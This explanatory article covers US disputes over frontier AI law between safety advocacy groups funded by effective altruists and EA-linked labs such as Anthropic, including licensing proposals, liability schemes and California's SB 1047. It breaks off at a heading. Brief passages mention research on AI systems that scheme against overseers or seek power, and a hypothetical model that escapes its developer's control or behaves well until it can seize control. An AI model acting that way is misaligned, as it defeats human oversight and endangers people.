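# Disputes over AI regulation between effective-altruist safety advocates and the AI labs linked to effective altruism

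## Effective altruists, the groups they fund and the labs linked to them

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. EA donors have funded several groups that campaign for AI safety law in the United States. Some of the same donors were early investors in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and a number of Anthropic's early and senior staff came from the movement. Since 2024 the campaigners and the company have often disagreed about how strict the law should be, first over the California bill SB 1047, then over later state bills, and most recently over a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026.

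### How effective altruists came to work on AI

Effective altruism traces back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a math problem and asking which causes save the most lives per dollar. Malaria bed nets did well on that test, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement, still recommends them.

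Effective altruists took up AI risk through the same kind of comparison between causes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little other donors already spend on it) and tractability (how much more money would help). A technology that might kill most people scores very high on importance even if the chance is small, and few donors were funding work on AI safety a decade ago. Coefficient Giving (2025) also argues that competing companies will tend to spend too little on safety, because the rewards for advancing AI are immediate and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. This is an ordinary argument about externalities, and it doesn't depend on the rest of effective altruism.

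Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes a research team that Open Philanthropy set up around 2019 to investigate whether the danger from AI is real. The team's working summary of its hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." It wrote reports on when transformative systems might arrive, how quickly capabilities might then grow, and how much the economy might change. Under "AI bad," it studied AI systems that seek power for ends their developers did not intend, systems that scheme against their overseers, and small groups of people who use AI to stage a coup. The team modeled its work on GiveWell's published analysis of bed nets, which a distrustful reader can check line by line. Forecasts about machines that do not yet exist are much harder to check. Carlsmith calls the questions "intimidatingly difficult" and says the team expected most readers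 not to engage in such depth.

Only part of the movement works on AI. Coefficient funds more than a dozen causes, including air quality, lead poisoning and the treatment of farm animals. But outsiders now most associate effective altruism with the belief that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Trump administration officials targeted that belief in 2026.

### The money

Coefficient began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By its own count, it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, and it has funded AI safety since 2015. It is now trying to attract other donors, who supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025. It is still the biggest funder of AI safety "by far",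 according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of the field's donors.

The other recurring funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn assigns each evaluator a weight based on how far to defer to them. A program uses these estimates and weights to calculate grant amounts, which Tallinn can still adjust. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended funding for the 2025 round.

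Whether Tallinn counts as an EA donor is a matter of judgement. Members of the movement commonly list Tallinn among its largest funders. Tallinn's 2025 grant round included $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, but also $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank. Tallinn's long record in the movement justifies the label, but several of the groups below are "EA-funded" mainly or only because of Tallinn, and a stricter definition would exclude them.

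### The groups

An EA-funded advocacy group is an organisation that campaigns for AI safety laws and has received substantial money from EA donors, whether or not its staff call themselves effective altruists.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, field-building and advocacy, fits that description most clearly. *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a $5,160,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for general support. Open Philanthropy gave another $4,025,729 in April 2023. *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) announces a further $1,866,559, which Open Philanthropy called an "exit grant", enough for about one year of operations. The three grants total roughly $11 million, and the last was due to run out around the end of 2024. Tallinn continued to support CAIS. In the 2025 round, the fund recommended $289,000 for CAIS, less than the $433,911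 it had already awarded CAIS before the round closed, and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the separate body through which CAIS lobbies.

Encode started as a youth organisation called Encode Justice and co-sponsored SB 1047 with CAIS's lobbying arm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025, with nearly all of it coming from evaluators on the fund's "Freedom" track. Encode is therefore EA-funded through Tallinn, but the funding is weak evidence of what the people who run Encode believe.

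Four volunteers launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023 to urge Congress to pass what its director, Green-Lowe, called "strong AI safety legislation". It never had more than ten full-time employees. A former staff member writes in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CAIP several grants. In 2025 Green-Lowe appealed to effective altruists for donations because CAIP's usual EA donors had declined to continue, and soon afterwards CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the group was closing for lack of money. The former staff member blames funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard, but also blames CAIP for hiring too quickly and losing two founding team members early.

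LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, is a legal research institute that had 28 staff at the end of 2025. It drafts model legislation and briefs legislators but does not run campaigns. *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, traces it to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. The entry lists funding up to 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds and the Future Fund, which made grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. LawAI's current funding is less clear. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports $5.1 million in expenses and thanks foundations and individuals without naming them, and Tallinn's published 2025 list does not include it.

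The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Thomas Larsen, one of its research leads, had earlier founded CAIP. The project says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Its September 2025 update reported a new $1.44 million grant from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). The fund lists $2,035,000; the difference is a $500,000 promise to match other people's gifts and $95,000 paid earlier. The project counts as EA-funded because of Tallinn's share, though more than half of the new money came from donors it did not name.

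### Anthropic's ties, and OpenAI's

An EA-linked lab is an AI company with documented ties to effective altruism through its founders, investors, board members or staff. The term also covers companies that do not accept the label, such as Anthropic.

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism go back to 2021, when siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it with several colleagues from OpenAI. According to the EA Forum, Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried, then one of the movement's largest donors and later convicted of fraud, led the second, of $580 million. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will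 it go?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist." It also reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer is a news site about AI funded mainly by Coefficient. In 2025, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary shareholders with a say over the company's board.

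Anthropic's leaders describe these ties differently. When *Wired* asked about effective altruism in 2025, Daniela Amodei answered "I don't identify with that terminology" and called the term a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee who had also signed the giving pledge, said that some colleagues were effective altruists but that it was "not a theme of the organization". In response, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the EA Forum, set the quotations beside a list of ties like the one above and called it dishonest to suggest the connection was weak. An Anthropic employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than actual EA organisations, and that the quotations taken alone gave a misleading picture. That seems about right. The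 leaders are entitled to refuse the label, but refusing it in 2025 does not change who founded, financed and joined the company.

OpenAI was linked to effective altruism through philanthropy and board seats. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to it in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Karnofsky sat on its board until 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and both left when Altman returned within days. People close to the movement still disagree about the motive. In the comments on the same Forum post, one writer argued that Altman's dealings with the board were reason enough to dismiss him and that Adam D'Angelo, a director with no known EA background, had also voted to do so. Another replied that by the end both sides treated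 the fight as a referendum on effective altruism and AI safety. The board-level tie ended when Toner and McCauley left, but people with EA views have continued to work at OpenAI, as they have at Google DeepMind.

### Belief, money and office

People arguing about "the EAs" and AI law tend to conflate sharing effective altruism's beliefs, taking its donors' money, and acting on behalf of its organisations. A person or group can do one of these without the others. Many computer scientists fear catastrophic risk from AI but have never been involved in the movement. The Foundation for American Innovation took Tallinn's money but is not an effective altruist body. An Anthropic engineer who gives a tenth of each paycheck to malaria charities shares the movement's beliefs but does not speak for any of its institutions at work.

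Karnofsky acted for an EA organisation while overseeing grants at Open Philanthropy, and recognised that this was a problem. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that one reason he left Open Philanthropy was confusion about how much say he still had in its grants, which his marriage to Anthropic's president made worse.

Shared belief also doesn't reliably predict which side a person takes on a bill. The Anthropic employee on the Forum pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people associated with effective altruism as well.

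### The legal tools and the bills

The disputed laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The laws usually identify these companies by computing power, revenue or spending. They address catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, mass injury or very large financial damage, and each law sets its own threshold.

Disclosure rules make a developer publish its safety practices and test results. Independent evaluation means that an outside body assesses a developer's models and safeguards. Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model. Some proposals give government only a blocking power, which lets it stop a release or have a model withdrawn but ordinarily requires no permit. Liability makes a developer pay for harm its model causes, either when it was careless (negligence) or regardless of care (strict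 liability). Pre-harm enforcement lets a government sue or penalise a developer for unsafe practices before any harm occurs. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, either by setting a minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or a maximum that they may not (a ceiling).

Unlike most of these tools, liability applies after harm has occurred. LawAI sees this as an advantage because the remedy can fit what happened, and notes that the prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to adopt safety procedures early. CAIP's model law, the Responsible AI Act, combined mandatory audits with a blocking power and new liability rules.

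The measures that recur are these, dated by when each first became public.

| Date | Measure | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Hawley–Blumenthal framework | One-page outline by two US senators |
| February 2024 | California SB 1047 | State bill |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI Act | Model federal bill by CAIP |
| December 2024 | Romney–Reed–Moran–King bill | US Senate bill |
| January 2025 | California SB 53 | State bill |
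| March 2025 | New York RAISE Act | State bill |
| May 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws | Part of a federal budget bill |
| 2025–26 session | Illinois frontier AI bills | State bills |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft federal bill | Leaked draft |

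## Licensing and liability: what safety advocates asked for

The strictest proposals from safety advocates relied on licensing or liability. Some advocates wanted one, some wanted both, and many settled for weaker measures.

Licensing had prominent backers at first. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models. Four months later, the subcommittee's two senior members, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline of such a system.

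### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The one-page outline that Senator Blumenthal's office released would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Victims could sue AI companies directly, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from suits over what their users post, does not cover AI.

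The one-page framework did not define how capable a model had to be before its developer needed a licence, or when the oversight body should refuse one. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would have to define the key elements before anyone could license these companies properly. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. The two senators did not introduce a bill on testing frontier models until September 2025, and it was much milder than the framework.

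### The Center for AI Policy's model act

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) worked out much of the missing detail in a complete draft law that any member of Congress could adopt. Green-Lowe argued in CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that private companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully", so Congress had to monitor the technology and prepare to intervene quickly. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) then went through the draft clause by clause in *RTFB*.

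The act would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems by how much concern they warrant. The lower tiers initially depend on how much computation a developer uses in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A system trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP is low-concern, and its developer has no obligations under the act. A system above that threshold is medium-concern, and its developer must register the training plan in advance, test the system every month, and stop and report if it scores 80% on any of the agency's danger benchmarks. Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules for frontier models, thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low.

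A system is high-concern if it is at or very near the frontier or has a capability that could pose a major security risk. Only developers of high-concern systems need permits, and they need four: one for the hardware, one to train the system, one to possess the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and one to deploy it. Each permit covers a particular system or set of machines. A company must apply again to add features or to offer the model to a substantially different group of users. Developers of specialised tools such as weather forecasters and fraud detectors can use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

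An applicant for a training permit must state the most capable system it intends to build and explain why that system would be safe. It must also give a theory that predicts how the system's abilities will develop, and a plan for what to do if the prediction fails, up to a full halt. An applicant for a deployment permit needs evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, and a plan to monitor the system and shut it down. Officials also consider how far the system could help someone make a biological weapon, speed up AI research, or survive and copy itself without human help. They score the application on these points and on the applicant's resources and reputation, and they can demand outside audits and liability insurance. The act does not set a passing score.

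Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, fit badly into this scheme because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. Under the act, officials must weigh the benefits of open development and may not issue automatic refusals. Mowshowitz still did not see how a high-concern open model could pass.

Three judges, drawn at random from officials appointed by the agency's head, decide each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. A company that loses can appeal to a standing board, which may consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. Training a model after a refusal is a felony, and the act's felonies carry 10 to 25 years in prison.

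The agency would also have a year to define "extremely high-concern" systems and thirty months to write the rules for deploying them. It would have to consider, among other things, whether the developer has mathematical proof that the system is aligned. No developer of a large language model had such a proof in 2024, and Mowshowitz read the clause as a ban for now.

The emergency powers drew the most alarm. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or stop frontier development.

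A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower version. It exempted systems with limited applications and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would examine a model, and a federal office would review their findings before issuing a deployment permit. The proposal kept the emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties.

### Approval bills from late 2024 to 2026

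U.S. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in December 2024. It would have overseen frontier models, advanced chips and the cloud companies that rent out computing power.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal followed with a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill requires only participation, so a developer could still release a model that did badly on every test. The senators had earlier put licensing first, but now wanted to collect evidence before deciding on it. The Secretary of Energy would take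 up the licensing question and have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress.

In 2026 several lawmakers proposed more direct powers. A bipartisan House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This resembles CAIP's emergency clause, but without the permits. In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it judged unsafe, with an appeal to federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would also impose a duty of care. An aide and a lobbyist said in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the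 Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

The bill most similar to the 2024 model act is the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and allies in the House put forward on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Wilkins explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) that the department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and could redefine "advanced" as the technology improved. Developers would have to open their data centres and digital systems to the department's secretary. The worst offenders could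 go to prison for 20 years, and the department could bar employees from the industry for ten years. Wilkins thought it unclear whether moderate Democrats would support the bill.

### The argument over licensing

The case for licensing runs through five premises:

1. A frontier model could cause a catastrophe.
2. Competing companies will take too little care to prevent one.
3. Examiners can recognise a dangerous model before release, at least often enough to justify the delay.
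4. Acting after release would be too late, because nobody can recall published weights or undo mass deaths.
5. The officials who hold the power will use it for safety.

A reader who rejects the first premise need not consider the rest. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to apply existing law sector by sector. People who do fear a catastrophe argue mostly about the third and fifth premises.

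Testing is still a young science, and Anthropic conceded in 2026 that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist. Even when a proposal seems practical, Lorica asks who sets the criteria and who decides that a model is safe enough. An examiner with poor tests will pass some dangerous models and delay some harmless ones, and a permit may give the public more confidence than the tests deserve. Green-Lowe replied that doing nothing is also a choice, one in which "private companies can deploy any AI model regardless of the danger". In the Center for AI Policy's view, an audit puts "a second pair of eyes" on the largest systems. That is a fair answer to people who want no rules at all, but a weaker argument against the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which also provides for outside review but does not make a release depend on the findings.

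Rules also become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP means little once developers can build the same capabilities with a tenth of the computing power. CAIP proposed letting the agency revise its definitions and scoring criteria as the technology changed, with a yearly review of the permit thresholds. But an agency that can rewrite its rules quickly is harder for Congress and the courts to restrain. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, called the act the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had ever read. His best example was a clause that would have let the agency reissue a rule Congress had struck down, treating it as new, if it changed one threshold or penalty by 20%. Mowshowitz defended most of the draft but wanted that clause removed.

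Large companies may gain from licensing because they can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more revenue. The 2024 act added to this advantage by considering an applicant's reputation, which a newcomer lacks. However, it offered small businesses fee relief and barred anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years from the agency's senior posts. The $1 billion exemption of 2025 addresses the concern better because startups below that threshold need no permit, but it does less for a company about to cross the threshold and compete with the leaders.

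The fear that officials will abuse licensing power has become more concrete since 2024. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called CAIP's act an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", the legal term for government censorship before publication. By August 2026 the Trump administration had drawn up a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The administration had also used export controls against Anthropic. The center considers the way it did so unprecedented and a threat to every other developer, and describes the result as a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

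Advocates can draw two lessons from that episode. First, an administration willing to punish a company would find a permit office very useful, particularly one that scores reputation. Second, leaving licensing out of the law did not protect Anthropic, because this administration put pressure on the company without any licensing statute. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have protected it better. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a president who believes an AI system is about to cause a disaster will try to stop it whatever the law says, so Congress may as well set the terms beforehand. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, described the whole act as narrow rules with emergency backstops. The word "narrow" fits the 2025 version much better than the 2024 draft, which had a 10²⁴ threshold and four permits.

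### Anthropic on licensing

Anthropic was initially closer to supporting licensing than its later reputation suggests. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outside parties and government security experts, before the public could use them. Such a rule amounts to requiring approval before release. Amodei also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage and asked Congress to fund it.

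Over the next two years the company asked for disclosure rules instead. By the summer of 2026 it had partly returned to its earlier position. In its framework for advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but without "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". It proposed licensing the evaluators who examine models, but not the models. The options it listed included letting an agency act if a developer skipped its evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the assessment found a significant remaining risk of catastrophe. One suggested safeguard would bar the agency from relying on its own opinion of the risk.

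Anthropic's options would let a company release a model if the government did nothing, whereas CAIP's act would keep the model unreleased until the government issued a permit.

In May 2025, two years after suggesting a licence, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

### Four kinds of liability

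Liability is attractive partly because, unlike licensing, it does not require an official to know in advance which models are dangerous. The developer knows more about its own model than any official, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. The argument for liability also assumes that victims can prove what caused their losses and that the company can pay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, developed this argument furthest in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His proposal combines several legal tools that people often confuse with one another.

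Under negligence, the ordinary rule in American accident law, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Weil thinks this is too weak for advanced AI because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. A company could take every precaution known to the field, release a model that kills people, and owe nothing. Courts applying this rule also tend to examine the precautions a company took and seldom its decision to go ahead at all.

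Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the model caused the harm. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives, which remain risky however careful people are. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI the same way.

Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that condition and have courts award them after small accidents that reveal a much larger danger. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $50 million of damage before engineers stop it. If the same failure could easily have killed a million people, the company would pay for having run that risk as well as for the $50 million.

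Compulsory insurance requires a developer to show, before deploying a model, that someone can pay for any damage. Weil would raise the required cover as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. An insurer that has to pay for disasters will want to inspect the model and will charge more for a riskier one. If no insurer will offer cover, the developer cannot deploy the model, so a strict insurance rule works rather like a licence issued by an insurer instead of a regulator.

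### A worked example

To show how the mechanism works with hypothetical numbers, suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and that the company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt.

Expected harm: 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Expected liability: 1/1,000 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

The company bears 5% of the expected harm, and other people bear the rest. A safeguard that cost $2 billion and halved the chance of disaster would spare society $5 billion in expected harm, so it would be worth buying. But it would save the company only $0.25 billion in expected damages, so a company that considered only money would not buy it.

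Strict liability does not close this gap, because the company could not pay for all the harm under any standard of care. A negligence rule would widen the gap, since some victims would lose their cases. Requiring the company to carry another $500 billion of insurance would double the expected payout to $1 billion, still only a tenth of the expected harm. Nobody would be left to sue in the worst case, where an AI system kills nearly everyone.

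Weil designed the punitive damages for this problem. Courts can collect the missing $9.5 billion in cases over smaller accidents, provided that the same flaw causes these accidents more often than it causes the catastrophe. The rarer the accidents are, the more a court must award for each.

| Chance of a revealing small accident (stipulated) | Punitive damages needed per accident | Can the company pay? |
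|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $95 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 20 | $190 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 50 | $475 billion | Barely |
| 1 in 100 | $950 billion | No |

With these numbers, the small accident has to be at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe. That may be realistic for some dangers, such as a model that sometimes ignores instructions, because it will probably do so in minor ways first. It is less realistic for an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize control, or for a terrorist who needs to succeed only once. A judge or jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, a kind of estimate that critics say a licensing agency cannot make.

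The example ignores that real executives care about things other than money, but it still gives a good reason not to rely on liability alone for the largest risks. Liability works best for harms that a company can survive paying for. Larger harms require a safeguard before release, such as an audit, an insurance requirement or a permit. CAIP's 2024 act included all of these, along with strict liability and punitive damages.

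Critics of strict liability also worry that it would make companies too cautious. A company captures only part of the value of a new medicine that its model helps to discover, so if it has to pay for all the harm its models cause, it may hold back models that would do more good than damage. Small companies may have the most trouble buying insurance. A lawsuit over a disaster can also take years, and the company may release several more generations of models in that time. Advocates answer that strict liability at least lets developers choose their own precautions, and that the threat of a lawsuit influences their decisions long before a case reaches court.

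### Liability bills and liability shields

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, wrote strict liability into a model state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The act declares the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer is strictly liable if its models kill 100 people, seriously injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage apply to twelve-month totals.

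Every frontier developer that contributed to the model is liable for the full amount, and the developers can divide the cost among themselves. This helps victims when some of the developers are bankrupt. A company that releases model weights is liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe they cause in the five years after release, including through versions modified by others. Businesses that only use or resell a model are exempt, and developers cannot shift the cost to them by contract. Developers also cannot argue in their defense that the model acted on its own.

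The model act leaves out the parts of Weil's scheme that deal with a bankrupt company. It does not require insurance, and it does not cover an accident that kills 20 people and reveals a much greater danger, because 20 deaths fall below the threshold. Victims of such an accident would have to rely on ordinary law, which the act preserves.

The *AI LEAD Act*, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, is broader but less focused on catastrophe. It would make developers and deployers liable for harm to businesses and consumers, restrict the contract terms that companies use to escape liability, and create a federal right to sue.

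Other lawmakers have tried to reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers from civil suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products with clients, if the developer publishes certain technical information about the model. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further and shield a frontier developer even from claims over mass deaths or billion-dollar losses, if the company had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it.

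Anthropic's own framework is consistent with that opposition. Anthropic wrote that complying with federal safety rules should not give a company immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability, and that state common-law claims should survive. This would preserve developers' existing liability, but it falls well short of the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute wants, and the framework does not include compulsory insurance.

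### Advocates who asked for more, and for less

Safety advocates never agreed on what to ask for. The campaign group ControlAI proposed a regulator that would enforce bans as well as licensing, including a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The bans would apply even to models too small to need a licence. CAIS's lobbying arm and Encode asked for less in SB 1047, which relied partly on liability and did not require developers to get the state's permission.

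A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders gives a better idea of what the wider coalition could agree on. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington advocacy group, signed it alongside the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, and consumer groups with no particular tie to effective altruism. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. They called these demands the minimum for a federal law, and did not ask for licensing or strict liability. Some may well want licensing too, since a joint letter contains only what everyone will sign; the Future of Life Institute had published its strict-liability bill two months earlier.

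Legal researchers close to the movement also differed over priorities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for LawAI, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. Bullock still judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Those laws differed from the approach CAIP set out in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found an emerging consensus in bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and elsewhere that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

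## Enforcement before harm occurs: the dispute over California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024. The bill did not require a permit to train or release a model, but until August it would have let the state's attorney general seek fines from a frontier developer with poor safety practices, even if its models had never hurt anyone. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of that power, and they removed much of it. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

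### What the bill required in July 2024

By 3 July, legislators had amended SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), eight times. The 3 July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but only a new law could lower the $100 million threshold.

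The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but harm from information that people could get elsewhere did not.

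Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol". This plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to name the tests the developer would run and the results it would accept, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to state when the developer would shut the model down.

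The bill required a developer to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and to add reasonable safeguards, before releasing it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this judgement itself, without an official's approval, and the Assembly committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system. Each year a senior executive had to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. The company also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year.

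A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certifications, write guidance and advise the attorney general on possible violations. Developers would have to consider its guidance but would not have to follow it. Other clauses would protect whistleblowers, make cloud companies check the identity of very large customers, require uniform public prices for access to models and computing power, and call for a public computing cluster named CalCompute.

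Under the July version of the bill, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation from 2026 on, of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. On a $100 million training run, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. The state could seek these fines without showing that anyone had suffered harm, but a judge could order the developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the state showed harm, theft or an imminent risk to public safety.

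### The sponsors and their funders

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help write and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Only the first had a clear financial link to effective altruism at the time. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, was funded during the campaign partly by Open Philanthropy's exit grant. It also had support from Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round and so had money on both sides of the dispute. Tallinn's fund recommended a grant for Encode only after the veto, so the grant is poor evidence of who paid for Encode's work on the bill. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group outside the movement that mainly wanted to spread AI's benefits more widely through projects such as CalCompute.

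### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

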